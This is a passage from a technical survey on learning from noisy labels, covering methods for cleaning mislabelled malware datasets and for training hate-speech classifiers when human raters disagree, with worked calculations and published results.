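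The noise table can come from the counts in confident learning or from a sample of files that analysts have checked. *From Grim Reality to Practical Solution* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) also describes methods that learn the table as part of the network. This is convenient but risky, because the same labels can have more than one explanation. If 80% of the files of some type are labeled "malicious", all of them may be malicious and a fifth of the labels wrong, or all the labels may be right and a fifth of the files benign. The noisy labels alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases, so the method needs a further assumption.

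A single table also doesn't help much with systematic errors. In the earlier example of a new family that antivirus engines miss 90% of the time, ordinary training gives a typical member a 10% probability of being malicious. Only 4.5% of the malware in that example is mislabelled, so loss correction raises the probability to just 0.1 / (1 − 0.045), or 10.5%. To fix the error, the table would need a separate row for the new family, and nobody can write that row without already knowing that the engines miss the family.

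### Differential Training

Networks tend to fit correct labels before wrong ones, so an example whose loss stays high for a long time may be mislabelled. In *Differential Training*, Xu, Li and Deng (2021) found this signal weak in a single network and tried comparing two. They trained one on all the apps in a dataset and the other, of the same design, on a small random subset. After every pass through the data, they recorded the loss of each app in the subset in both networks. Apps with correct labels tended to have similar loss patterns. The program treated the outliers as mislabelled, flipped their labels, and repeated the process with new subsets until it met a stopping rule.

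The researchers tested this with three Android malware detectors, each on its own dataset. About 10% of the training labels were wrong. The table shows the share of those wrong labels left after cleaning and each detector's F-score against the correct labels.

| Detector | Apps | Wrong labels remaining | F-score before cleaning | F-score after cleaning | F-score with all labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
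| SDAC | 69,000 | 12.6% | 89.04 | 97.19 | 97.71 |
| Drebin | 129,000 | 17.4% | 73.20 | 84.40 | 93.34 |
| DeepRefiner | 110,000 | 35.3% | 91.37 | 93.41 | 93.59 |

Cleaning recovered more than 90% of the lost performance for SDAC and DeepRefiner, but only about 56% for Drebin. Yet over a third of DeepRefiner's wrong labels remained after cleaning, compared with 17% of Drebin's. The number of errors a tool removes is therefore a poor guide to how much the classifier will improve. Some detectors tolerate label errors better than others, and the errors that survive cleaning may be the harmful ones.

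Xu and colleagues developed the method in a pilot on 50,000 apps with 10% of the labels flipped at random. To be sure of the original labels, they first discarded every app whose VirusTotal results had changed since August 2016, about 10% of the collection. This made sense for testing the method, but it also removed many of the apps that are hard for antivirus engines to classify, which are the most likely to have wrong labels in practice.

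Wang and colleagues later reported that MalWhiteout outperformed Differential Training by 8% to 218%, depending on the setting, and ran 70 to 249 times faster. Much of the speedup comes from not retraining two networks repeatedly.

### Why methods from image recognition did poorly

Many methods for learning from noisy labels come from image recognition. Wu and colleagues tested eight of them on the task of assigning files to a malware family or a benign class. Their Windows dataset had 6,174 malicious files from 11 families and 500 benign ones. At least three analysts, each with more than five years' experience, had examined every malicious file, so the labels are unusually trustworthy. To create realistic errors, the researchers checked whether any antivirus vendor had labeled a file differently and, if so, replaced the correct label with one of those alternatives. This made 13.88% of the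 training labels wrong.

The table compares the eight methods with ordinary training. The last column gives results for Locky, a rare ransomware family. All figures are averages over six runs.

| Method | What it does | Average accuracy (%) | Accuracy on Locky (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Uses the noisy labels as they are | 93.08 | 44.33 |
| Co-teaching+ | Trains only on examples that seem clean | 87.39 | 2.00 |
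| MentorMix | Favours examples that seem clean and blends others with them | 92.34 | 41.17 |
| Bootstrap | Mixes recorded labels with predictions | 92.92 | 46.33 |
| LRT | Chooses between the recorded and predicted label | 92.52 | 42.50 |
| Noise-adaption | Learns a noise table | 92.65 | 40.83 |
| LIO | Learns a noise table | 92.30 | 38.00 |
| GCE | Uses a loss less sensitive to wrong labels | 92.15 | 36.33 |
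| ELR | Limits changes late in training | 91.84 | 34.50 |

On average, none of the eight methods did better than ordinary training. Bootstrap was slightly better on Locky, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Co-teaching+ almost stopped recognising Locky. The test set had 100 files from each class, so Locky alone accounts for more than half of that method's drop in average accuracy.

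The methods did a little better on a larger Android dataset, where 47.5% of the training labels were wrong. MentorMix raised average accuracy from 73.00% to 75.52%, a gain unlikely to be due to chance. Wu and colleagues' general statement that existing methods could not beat ordinary training is therefore slightly too strong. But the classifiers still missed almost all test files from a rare family called Dnotua, recognising 2.67% with ordinary training, 3.75% with MentorMix, and none with Co-teaching+.

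Wu and colleagues blame mainly the extreme differences in family size and the high noise rates. The largest Android family had about 300 times as many training files as Dnotua, which had 36. Their third reason is that the noise rate differs greatly between families, because malware authors use different tricks to hinder analysis. In the Windows data, it ranged from 0.2% for the WannaCry ransomware to 75% for the Gamarue family. The family sizes imply that Gamarue alone accounted for half of the 760 wrong training labels. The overall noise rate of 14% was an average of families with almost perfect labels and a few where most labels were wrong.

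Wu and colleagues' own method, MORSE, keeps all the files but discards labels that look unreliable. It then trains on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled files, giving more weight to labelled files from small families. They report that MORSE clearly outperformed the existing methods on both datasets, even though more than half of the labels in some families were wrong.

The Windows result is the better evidence. For the Android files, the "correct" labels came from a majority vote of antivirus vendors, while the noisy ones came from a single vendor. A method can score well on these files by learning to agree with most vendors, even on files that most of them get wrong.

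### How cleaning deletes rare attacks

Locky had only 57 training files, and 31 of them had the wrong label. The 26 correctly labeled files are rare, they may resemble files with other labels, and the network learns them slowly. Mislabeled files share these traits, so a method that keeps only examples that fit the general pattern is likely to discard the correct files too.

Confident learning can make the labels of new malware worse. Suppose a dataset contains 100 files from a new malware family, and antivirus engines caught only 10 of them, so the other 90 are labelled benign. A classifier trained on these labels gives every file in the family a malicious probability of about 10%. Confident learning then keeps the 90 wrong "benign" labels, because they agree with the classifier, and flags the 10 correct "malicious" labels as errors. If an engineer accepts these suggestions, the next classifier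 is trained with all 100 files labelled benign.

Xu and colleagues assume that most labels in the dataset are correct. This example easily meets that assumption if the other labels are good, yet cleaning still makes the labels worse. The result depends on whether most labels are correct among similar files. Using several classifiers doesn't solve the problem either. In Wang and colleagues' pilot, a second detector was useful because the labels were flipped at random, which led the two detectors to flag different correct labels as wrong. If all the detectors are trained on the same 90 wrong labels, they will probably all flag the 10 correct ones as mistakes.

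As with the botnet traffic in CICIDS2017, losing such a small family would barely change overall accuracy. If engineers clean the test set with the same tool, the new classifier may even score higher for missing the family.

### Cleaning labels on new malware

*Mitigating emergent malware label noise in DNN-based Android malware detection* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examined malware that VirusTotal had labelled benign because it was a new variant. Wang and colleagues had reported that MalWhiteout found most of VirusTotal's wrong labels as well as randomly flipped ones, but Li and colleagues found that it did much worse on new malware than on random flips.

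The tool MalCleanse estimates how uncertain a neural network is about each app, then looks for anomalies and treats apps with high uncertainty as mislabelled. The idea is that a new malicious app labelled "benign" will often look different from ordinary benign apps, even if the network's best guess is "benign". In a test where 40.61% of the labels were wrong, MalCleanse identified the wrong labels with an F1 of 80.32%. Its overall F1 was 40.9% higher than MalWhiteout's.

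Li and colleagues also report that MalCleanse reduced label noise by about 25.25%. *Software Security and Testing*, a research summary from the tool's developers, describes the reduction as about 25 percentage points. Only this reading fits the F1 score, and it means the noise rate fell from about 41% to about 15%.

This is an improvement on a hard problem, but the high noise rate inflates the F1 score. With 40.61% of labels wrong, a tool that flagged every label would have an F1 of 58%. If MalCleanse flips the labels it flags, the published figures imply that it caught about 77% of the wrong labels and also flagged about 10% of the correct ones.

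Suppose the tool had the same two rates on 10,000 labels of which only 5% were wrong. It would flag 385 of the 500 wrong labels and 950 of the 9,500 correct ones. Flipping every flagged label would leave 1,065 wrong labels, more than twice as many as before. The tool might behave differently on such data, but a security team should estimate what share of its own labels are wrong before letting any program change them automatically.

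Using uncertainty to find wrong labels can also hurt rare classes. A network's predictions may be uncertain for a new malicious app with a wrong label, but also for an unusual benign app or a rare attack that is labeled correctly.

Another way to handle missed malware is to trust only the "malicious" labels. *Contaminant Removal for Android Malware Detection Systems* (2017) uses positive and unlabelled learning, which treats apps labelled benign as apps of unknown class. The program learns what known malware looks like, searches the supposedly benign apps for similar ones, and removes them before training the detector. The paper reports significantly better detection after this step. The method suits antivirus labels, whose errors are mostly missed malware, and it leaves correct "malicious" labels alone. But because it finds hidden malware by its resemblance to known malware, it would probably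 miss a truly new family.

### Protecting rare classes

Badly calibrated probabilities cause part of the danger to rare classes. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the files it rates as 70% likely to be malicious should be malicious. On unbalanced data, classifiers tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. A cleaning tool that looks for low confidence in the recorded label will therefore flag the rare class too often.

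Chibane and colleagues tested the effect of calibration on an artificial dataset in which one class made up 90% of the examples and the other 10%. Each class had five wrong labels. The ten labels that an uncalibrated tool rated least likely to be correct all belonged to the small class. Deleting them would have removed at least five correctly labeled examples from that class and left all the errors in the large class. After calibration, the tool flagged examples from both classes.

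Calibration is simple and takes little compute. Engineers run the trained classifier on held-out examples, group them by confidence, and check how often each group's predictions are right. If 70% of the files with a score of 40% are malicious, the engineers change that score to 70%.

Chibane and colleagues tested this on 19 datasets of text and tables, several of them about spam or phishing. The labels came from rules of thumb, such as marking a film review positive if it contains the word "pleasant", so the errors were systematic. Noise rates ranged from 3% to 50%. The researchers removed the least trusted examples, trained a new classifier on the rest, and measured its loss on clean test data.

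Tools that used calibrated probabilities did significantly better. The main comparison used calibration examples with correct labels, which a security team would have to get from analysts. But Chibane and colleagues report that the benefit held with noisy labels or few examples. Calibration corrects a classifier's general tendency to assign too little probability to a rare class, but it can't help with a new attack family that is absent from the calibration set.

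Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Label Noise Meets Class Imbalance*, tried to protect rare Android malware families while correcting labels. Their system, RoMaC, removes the labels of the apps with the highest average loss and lets the classifier guess new ones. If the classifier is confident about a slightly altered version of an app, RoMaC trains it to give the same answer for a heavily altered version. This can spread mistakes, because a confident wrong guess becomes a training label. The team found that unbalanced data made wrong guesses much more common for rare families.

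RoMaC therefore gives guessed labels for rare families very little weight. It gives more weight to apps from those families that keep their original labels. The weight for a family with *n* apps is

w = *n*^(−μ)

where engineers choose μ. One public dataset has 1,530 apps from its largest family and 14 from a small one. With μ = 0.5, each app in the small family counts about 10 times as much as one in the large family, and with μ = 1, about 109 times as much. Large weights stop the classifier from ignoring the small family, but they also magnify any wrong labels recorded in it. Because no single setting suits every family, RoMaC trains several classifiers with different weights and takes a majority vote.

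Zhang and colleagues simulated label errors by obfuscating apps, which often causes antivirus engines to name the wrong family. With 30% of the apps obfuscated, RoMaC reached an accuracy of 87.1% and a macro-F1 (the average F1 across families, each counted equally) of 0.803. For the rare families alone, macro-F1 was 0.672, so they remained considerably harder to classify than common ones. With 70% obfuscated, accuracy fell to 72.1% and macro-F1 to 0.528. The team reports improvements of 6% to 20% over existing methods.

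### Expert review and its cost

The safest way to treat a suspect label is to have an analyst examine the file before anyone changes or deletes the label. Unlike a cleaning tool, an analyst can tell a new attack from a labelling mistake by finding out what the program does. But Wu and colleagues write that analysts may need hundreds or thousands of hours to establish whether a suspicious program is malicious.

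Labelling a malicious file can't usually take three analysts 100 hours each. At that rate, labelling every malicious file in Wu and colleagues' Windows dataset would have taken more than 900 working years. Many files in a malware family are probably near copies, which an analyst can recognise quickly. Even so, if a tool flagged 5% of the 3.2 million files in EMBER2024 and each check took an hour, reviewing the flagged files would take 80 analysts a year.

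Most teams can therefore review only a small part of their data, so the choice of files matters. If analysts check only the labels a tool has flagged, they will find the correct labels it flagged by mistake, but they will miss the 90 members of a new family whose wrong labels it did not flag. To find those, they also need to check some unflagged files. Random sampling is an inefficient way to do this. If a new family makes up 0.1% of a dataset, a random sample of 1,000 files has a 37% chance of containing none of it. Grouping similar files and checking a few from each group is much more likely to include small families.

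Engineers can then use the checked files as a trusted subset to estimate the noise table, calibrate the classifier, and test whether cleaning improved the results for each family. Some researchers build such collections from existing technical reports by experts, as in *AndroTruth* (2025), a dataset of Android malware. Using these reports saves labour, but they probably cover obscure or very recent families less well than malware that interested analysts.

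A small expert-labelled set can also help label a larger one. *CalmDroid Core Set Based Active Learning for Multi Label Android Malware Detection* (2025) uses active learning, in which a program chooses the examples most useful to label next. It aims to extend expert labels for app behaviours, such as sending text messages, to a large dataset with noisy labels. Its core-set strategy selects a small group of apps to represent the whole collection, so experts should see a wider range of apps than they would by checking the most suspicious labels.

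Known rare families take the least work to protect because they are small. Three analysts could check all 57 Locky training files in about a week, at two hours per file. An engineer can also set a rule that no program may delete or relabel an example from a family with fewer than, say, 100 files without an analyst's approval. This rule would have protected the 26 correctly labelled Locky files. It would not protect examples of a new, unnamed attack, so it should also cover any small group of similar files whose "malicious" labels a cleaning tool would change.

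## When raters disagree about what is harmful

An analyst can usually settle whether a file is malware, but not whether an insult is hateful. In the HateXplain dataset, three raters from a larger pool labelled each post "hateful", "offensive" or "normal", and they split on almost half of the training posts. Hiring experts would probably not remove most of these splits. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a misinformation study in which three professional fact-checkers all agreed on only half of the web links they judged.

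### Why raters disagree

Raters often have to guess at the context. Mathew and colleagues replaced the usernames in HateXplain with a placeholder, and the remaining text can be ambiguous. Some Black Americans use a word every day that is a slur when other people say it, and a rater who can't tell who wrote the post has to guess which is meant. A reply such as "exactly right" is harmless under a recipe but hateful under a call for violence. *Dealing with Annotator Disagreement in Hate Speech Classification* (Dehghan, Sen and Yanikoglu, 2025) describes an experiment in which raters labelled the same comments more consistently when they could see the surrounding conversation.

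Vague definitions are a second cause of disagreement. Dehghan and colleagues also cite a comparison in which agreement was 0.20 when raters followed their own sense of what was hateful, measured by Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among more than two raters. With detailed rules, it rose to 0.78. Much of this gain comes from whoever wrote the rules deciding the contested cases for everyone.

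Detailed rules don't remove all disagreement. Dehghan and colleagues had raters sort Turkish tweets into six categories and repeatedly revised the guidelines to clear up confusion. The guidelines count "Syrians should not vote" as discriminatory, and therefore as hate speech, but raters often labelled tweets of this kind as free of hate speech. The team describes the category as one of the most disputed.

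Raters can also agree on what a post means and how the labels are defined, but disagree about how severe a post must be to get a given label. Muhumuza and colleagues found that raters split on 67.9% of the HateXplain test posts with a majority label of "offensive", 50.5% of those labelled "hateful" and 35.5% of those labelled "normal". Different thresholds could explain this pattern, but so could carelessness, because "offensive" is the middle category and a careless rater can miss it in either direction.

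Muhumuza and colleagues concentrate on the border between "hateful" and "offensive", which accounts for 405 of the 950 test posts that split the raters. In the other 545, more than half, the raters disagreed about whether the post was harmful at all, with at least one choosing "normal" and at least one choosing another label. Whether a post is harmful matters more to a platform than the kind of harm.

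### How raters' beliefs affect their labels

Raters' beliefs partly predict how their ratings differ. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, and to answer questionnaires about their own attitudes. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were harmless posts in African American English, and five contained swearing but no insult to any group.

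Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the prejudiced posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) Raters who believed more strongly that hate speech does harm tended to rate the posts as more racist (0.53), and more politically conservative raters tended to rate them as less racist (−0.44). A rater's race made less difference. Black raters gave these posts an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.59 from white raters.

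Raters who scored high on racist beliefs were more lenient on prejudiced posts but more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Because the same person can be strict about some posts and lenient about others, an engineer can't correct for such differences by treating each rater as simply strict or lenient. Sap and colleagues then had 173 people rate 571 posts, with six raters per post. The raters' views on racism and on the harm of hate speech again predicted their ratings of prejudiced posts.

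Sap and colleagues asked for personal opinions and gave no definition of toxicity, so some of the variation could come from the vague question. Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, gave everyone the same definition and dropped people who failed test questions about it. The remaining 857 American adults labelled 56 posts about eight social groups and rated the intelligence of a typical member of each group from 1 to 8. Each extra point of rated intelligence went with 3% more "hate" labels on posts about that group and 25% lower odds of disagreeing with other raters. The first effect is small, about 23% over the whole scale. It may be smaller on ordinary posts, because the team picked posts that earlier raters had disagreed about.

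### Why three raters are too few

Three votes give little information about how contested a post is. Suppose 60% of all potential raters would call a post hateful and 40% would not. Three raters chosen at random would be unanimous 28% of the time, which would make the post look uncontested. In 35% of cases, the majority of the three would disagree with the majority of all potential raters. If two identical posts went to different sets of three raters, they would get different labels 46% of the time. For a classifier, these reversals are much like random noise in the labels.

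*DICES Dataset* (2023) describes a dataset with far more raters. It contains conversations for testing chatbot safety, including many in which the user tries to provoke a bad answer. A pool of 173 raters in the United States and India provided 60 to 70 ratings for each of 990 conversations. For a second set of 350 conversations, 123 American raters judged every conversation on 16 safety criteria, and the published results use the ratings from 104 of them.

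With 104 raters, the majority in the 60–40 example would go against the larger group only about 2% of the time. The raters also reported their demographics, and everyone in the second set judged the same conversations, so researchers can compare groups without worrying that one got harder examples. HateXplain does not allow this comparison because it has no information about its raters' backgrounds.

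### Four ways to train on a split vote

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) uses the Gab Hate Corpus, which contains 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen raters labeled the corpus, and most posts got three votes. One post reads "They should force the 'refugees' to wear this crap." Two raters called it hate speech and one did not. An engineer can use this 2–1 vote to train a classifier in at least four ways.

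A **majority vote** labels the post "hate" and discards the dissenting vote. Training then pushes the classifier's probability of "hate" towards 100%, as it would after a 3–0 vote.

**Soft labels.** The post gets the label "two-thirds hate, one-third not". If *p* is the classifier's probability of "hate", the loss is

−(2/3) ln *p* − (1/3) ln(1 − *p*)

The table compares this loss with the loss for the majority label, which is −ln *p*.

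| Probability of "hate" | Loss with majority label | Loss with soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 67% | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 1.03 |

When the classifier is trained on the majority label, its loss keeps falling as it becomes more confident in that label. A soft label of 67% "hate" instead makes the loss lowest when the classifier predicts a 67% probability of hate, and a confident prediction of "hate" has a higher loss than a prediction of 50%.

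This difference shrinks if the classifier sees many similar posts. If a share *s* of all potential raters would call such posts hateful, a majority of three does so with probability

3*s*² − 2*s*³

When *s* is 60%, this is 65%, so a classifier trained on majority votes would learn a score of about 65%, while one trained on soft labels would learn 60%. Both scores are above 50% whenever *s* is, so with enough data, soft labels should make a two-class classifier less confident without changing its decisions at the usual 50% threshold.

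Davani and colleagues trained a network with shared layers and a separate final layer for each of 18 raters. Three of the raters labelled the refugee post, two as "hate" and one as not hate. Training on that post updates the shared layers and those three raters' final layers, each towards the label its rater gave. To classify a new post, the network predicts all 18 raters' labels and takes the majority.

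When Davani and colleagues tested this method on posts held out of training, 6 of the 18 outputs for the refugee post were "hate", so the verdict was "not hate". A model trained on majority votes labeled the post "hate", matching the original 2–1 vote. But the variance of the 18 outputs also shows how contested the post is. It equals the share of "hate" outputs times the share of the others, or 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.22, close to the maximum of 0.25. Across the corpus, the variance averaged 0.049 when the verdict matched the majority label and 0.170 when it did not. A platform could therefore send high-variance posts to a human moderator.

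**Jury learning.** Gordon and colleagues also predict individual votes, but they let the operator choose whose votes count. Their model uses the text of a post, the rater's identity, and traits such as gender, race and political affiliation. The operator sets the makeup of a 12-person jury, for example six women and six men. The program draws many such juries from the dataset's raters, predicts each member's vote, and returns the verdict of the median jury. It also reports how many juries would have reached a different verdict.

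Suppose such a model predicted that five in six raters from refugee families would call the refugee post hateful, but only one in three other raters would. A jury with six members from each group would average seven votes for "hate" out of 12, so the post would count as hateful. A jury of 12 other raters would average four, too few for the post to count as hateful. The text and the predicted votes are the same in both cases, so the verdict depends only on who is on the jury.

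### What happened on HateXplain

Muhumuza and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of the language model BERT on HateXplain. The first used majority labels and the second used soft labels. The third had a separate output for each of the 106 raters who had labelled at least 50 training posts, and averaged the probabilities from those outputs. The first six rows of the table show how often each version matched the majority label. The last row shows each version's average confidence when it misclassified a post on the border between "hateful" and "offensive".

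| Measure | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Split posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Split between "hateful" and "offensive" only | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Split, with majority "hateful" | 74.3% | 73.0% | 76.0% |
| Split, with majority "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
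| Confidence when wrong on the border | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

All three versions were 22 to 28 percentage points less accurate on split posts than on unanimous ones, a gap that the overall accuracy of about 69% does not show. On split posts, no difference in accuracy between soft and majority labels was statistically significant. Soft labels did lower the model's confidence in its mistakes, as the two-class calculation suggests they should.

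The version with one output per rater was much less confident when it was wrong, which is useful if moderators review uncertain cases. But it was also less accurate on split posts, and it matched the majority label on only about a quarter of the split posts where that label was "offensive". One reason may be too little data per rater, since a rater with 50 training posts would have seen only about 14 with the majority label "offensive". Another possible reason, which Muhumuza and colleagues point to, is that averaging the outputs can hide minority views the model has learned.

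The confidence figures cover only the model's mistakes, but averaging 106 different opinions tends to lower its confidence on every post, including those it gets right. A platform would need to compare the model's confidence on right and wrong answers to know whether low confidence is a useful warning of a mistake.

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no change in training can repair the damage done by majority labels, so the problem has to be fixed earlier, when raters label the data. Their results show that three common training methods failed on this dataset. The broader conclusion is harder to support, partly because they tested only one dataset and one type of model, and partly because of how they scored the answers.

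### Scoring against the majority label

A perfect classifier would also do badly on posts with split votes if the test used majority labels. If 60% of all potential raters would call a post "hateful" and 40% would call it "offensive", the chance that three raters split 2–1 in favour of "hateful" is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The chance of a 2–1 split the other way is 3 × 0.6 × 0.4², or 28.8%. A classifier that always gave the population's majority answer, "hateful", would therefore match the label on only 43.2 / (43.2 + 28.8) = 60% of the posts with split votes.

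By the same calculation, a view held by any share *s* of the population is the majority view in a share *s* of the 2–1 votes. Accuracies of 55% to 61% on posts split between "hateful" and "offensive" may therefore be close to the best any classifier could achieve. We can't tell how close, because three votes per post are too few to estimate the population's views.

The published figures also suggest that many of the model's recorded errors matched a rater's label. On posts where the raters split two to one, the version trained on majority labels matched the majority 57.9% of the time and the dissenting rater 29.1% of the time. If both figures cover the same posts, about 69% of the answers counted as errors matched the dissenting rater's label. Scoring the model against each rater's vote would distinguish these answers from labels that no rater chose.

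The model's average confidence of 0.71 on the border posts it got wrong is still too high if the raters split close to evenly on them. A moderator who saw only the score would have little reason to suspect that the post was contested.

### Did the raters read the same words?

The case for different thresholds relies partly on the words that raters highlighted. Pairs of raters who chose different labels for a post highlighted much the same words, and Muhumuza and colleagues take this as evidence that the raters had read the post properly. The way Mathew and colleagues collected the highlights weakens this evidence.

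Raters highlighted words only after the vote, and only on posts whose majority label was "hateful" or "offensive". They were told to mark the words that could justify the final label, so a rater who had voted "offensive" on a post labelled "hateful" was supposed to explain the majority's choice. Mathew and colleagues say that they couldn't always get the original raters to do the highlighting, so some highlights may come from people who had not voted on the post.

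Raters can also easily highlight the same words in this dataset. Mathew and colleagues found the posts by searching for words on a list, so most posts contain an obvious word to mark. Three slurs appear in the highlights of 30% of the hateful posts. A hurried rater could mark the slur and ignore the rest of the sentence, including a word that reverses its meaning.

The overlap of 0.586 is still far above the roughly 0.13 expected if two people marked words at random, given that highlights average about 5.5 words in posts of about 23 words. The highlights show that people looked at the same parts of the posts, but not whether they disagreed about severity after careful thought or just voted hastily. A better test would be to ask the same raters to label the same posts again a few weeks later, because careless votes would change much more often than votes based on a stable threshold.

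### Results on other datasets

Results on other data are mixed about whether training on individual votes improves accuracy. On the Gab Hate Corpus, the model with one output per rater reached an F1 of 59.49 against the majority label, compared with 57.32 for ordinary training. Its precision was higher (59.0% versus 49.5%), but its recall was lower (60.0% versus 68.8%). This might suit a platform that worries more about wrongful removals than about missed hate speech. Raising the ordinary model's threshold might achieve some of the same gain.

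Davani and colleagues also trained 18 separate models, one for each rater. The F1 fell to 53.54, probably because some raters had labelled too few posts, and training took about seven times as long. Training one network with shared layers took only 9% longer than ordinary training. On a dataset of emotions in Reddit posts, labelled by 82 raters, the shared network beat ordinary training for two of six emotions. After the team removed raters with fewer than about 1,000 labels, the shared network did better on four, but the ranges of results still overlapped.

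A much larger experiment at Twitter found no reliable gain. Shin and Schoenauer Sebag (2022), in *Can we get smarter than majority vote?*, trained models to find "marginally abusive" tweets, which a platform might stop recommending but not remove. They used about 380,000 training tweets with 1.9 million individual labels. Their main measure was the area under the precision–recall curve, which combines precision at every level of recall into one number between 0 and 1.

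| Method | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.6854 |
| Votes weighted by each rater's estimated accuracy (Dawid–Skene) | 0.6861 |
| One output per rater, simpler version | 0.6818 |
| One output per rater, with a separate layer for each | 0.6756 |

The differences between these four methods were not significant over three training runs. Soft labels helped slightly in a separate comparison, raising the majority-vote model's score from 0.6811 to 0.6832, and Shin and Schoenauer Sebag recommend them. They also found that training on only 80% of the data made little difference. With so many examples, differences between individual votes probably average out, so individual labels might help more on a small dataset.

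The Twitter test, like the main tests on HateXplain and the Gab corpus, used majority labels as the correct answers. This favours a method trained to predict the majority label and does not reward predicting which raters would disagree with it.

Other researchers report better results from keeping raters' individual votes. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) grouped raters who tend to agree and modelled each group. On several datasets, this worked better than majority vote or one model per rater. The compromise is plausible because a model of a group has more labels to learn from than a model of one person. Dehghan and colleagues cite a similar experiment on English and Italian tweets, in which models trained on separate groups' labels found more of the hate speech than models trained on the combined labels.

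Soft labels look more useful for predicting disagreement. Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2025), in *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, compared models' uncertainty with the spread of raters' votes on emotions, film reviews and hate speech. For models trained on soft labels, the average correlation was between 0.29 and 0.38. The best method trained on majority labels, which averages several copies of the model, reached about 0.22 on emotions and 0.21 on film reviews, and much less on hate speech. Even the soft-label correlations are only moderate, so a platform that used these models' uncertainty to pick posts for human review would miss many contested ones. *Disagreeing Rationales* also reports that soft labels capture the variation in hate-speech judgements better than single labels.

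The Learning with Disagreements shared tasks, in which research teams compete on the same data, have made predicting how raters split a goal in itself. The 2021 and 2023 editions promoted soft labels, which represent that split, for both training and evaluation, and a third edition followed in 2025. A model that correctly predicts a 60–40 split can score well on soft labels even if it matches the majority label no more often than other models.

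### One decision and the people behind it

The best argument for a single label is that a platform has to choose one action for each post. It can remove the refugee post, leave it up or show it to fewer people, but it can't split the decision in proportion to the raters' votes. Users also need a rule they can follow, and similar posts should get similar treatment whichever raters happened to see them. The 18 raters of the Gab corpus have no special authority, so predicting each of their opinions doesn't by itself make a decision fairer.

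A platform can train a classifier on the individual votes and still make one decision about each post. It might remove a post if at least half of the predicted votes are "hate", or limit its reach if a third are. If the platform later changes the rule, it doesn't need to pay for new labels. If it trains on majority labels instead, it fixes the rule at one half before training starts and loses the information needed to change it.

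A single label also doesn't show whose judgement it records. Dehghan and colleagues retell an example in which five men and two women rate the sentence "women should just stay in the kitchen". Four of the men find it inoffensive, while the other man and both women find it offensive, so the majority label is "not offensive". Dehghan and colleagues also cite an experiment that grouped raters by how readily they saw abuse. A classifier trained on the lenient group's labels scored 87.5% on that group's test set and 64.5% on the strict group's.

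Commercial systems can have the same problem. Sap and colleagues compared scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, with different people's ratings. On posts prejudiced against Black people, its scores were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on the scale of racist beliefs. A customer who saw only the score could not know this.

Jury learning makes the choice of judges explicit. Gordon and colleagues tested it on 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, against 0.90 for an ordinary classifier, which gives one answer for everyone. Some improvement was inevitable, because only the jury model was given the rater's identity. More tellingly, the jury model's error was nearly the same for Asian raters (0.62) and Black raters (0.65),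 while the ordinary classifier's error was 0.83 for Asian raters and 1.12 for Black raters. A version of the jury model that was given each rater's groups but not their identity had a higher overall error of 0.81, so members of a group often disagree with one another.

Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators of online communities to design juries for an imaginary platform. The raters behind the original labels were 74% white. In the 16 juries the team could analyse, the share of non-white members was 2.9 times as high, and using these juries changed 14% of the classifier's decisions. The choice of raters can therefore matter in practice, though the juries' verdicts were predictions that no real jury confirmed.

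The method needs enough raters from each group to predict that group's votes, and background information about every rater, which most datasets lack. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend recruiting more raters from the communities that hateful posts target. They acknowledge that this would expose those people to repeated slurs and threats, and ask for voluntary participation, clear warnings, fair pay and mental-health support.

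They also propose replacing the labels "hateful" and "offensive" with a scale of harm from 1 to 5, which they expect to reduce disagreement about borderline cases. The evidence for this is mixed. Dehghan and colleagues had raters score the strength of hate speech from 0 to 10, and the scores within every hateful category covered the whole range. They also cite a study of sexism in an Austrian newspaper's forum, where raters using a scale from 0 to 4 often disagreed, especially about the exact degree. A scale would still show whether two raters were one point apart or four, which the labels "hateful" and "offensive" can't do.

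## More labels or better labels

A team with a fixed budget can buy many cheap labels or fewer careful ones. If the errors in the cheap labels are random, learning theory gives the rate at which additional labels make up for lower quality.

### The exchange rate for random errors

In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) worked out how many examples a program needs to pick a good rule from a list of *N* candidates that includes the correct one. They assume that each label has the same independent chance τ of being wrong and that the program picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

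The correct rule disagrees with a label only when the label is wrong, so its disagreement rate is τ. A bad rule that misclassifies a share ε of inputs disagrees when the rule is wrong and the label right, or when the rule is right and the label wrong:

ε(1 − τ) + (1 − ε)τ = τ + ε(1 − 2τ)

The gap between the two rules is therefore ε(1 − 2τ). For a rule that gets 5% of inputs wrong, the gap is 5 percentage points with clean labels, 3 points with 20% noise and 1 point with 40%. Both rates also vary by chance from sample to sample, and this variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples. To detect a gap one-fifth as large, the program needs 25 times as many examples. In general, random noise multiplies the data needed by

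1 / (1 − 2τ)²

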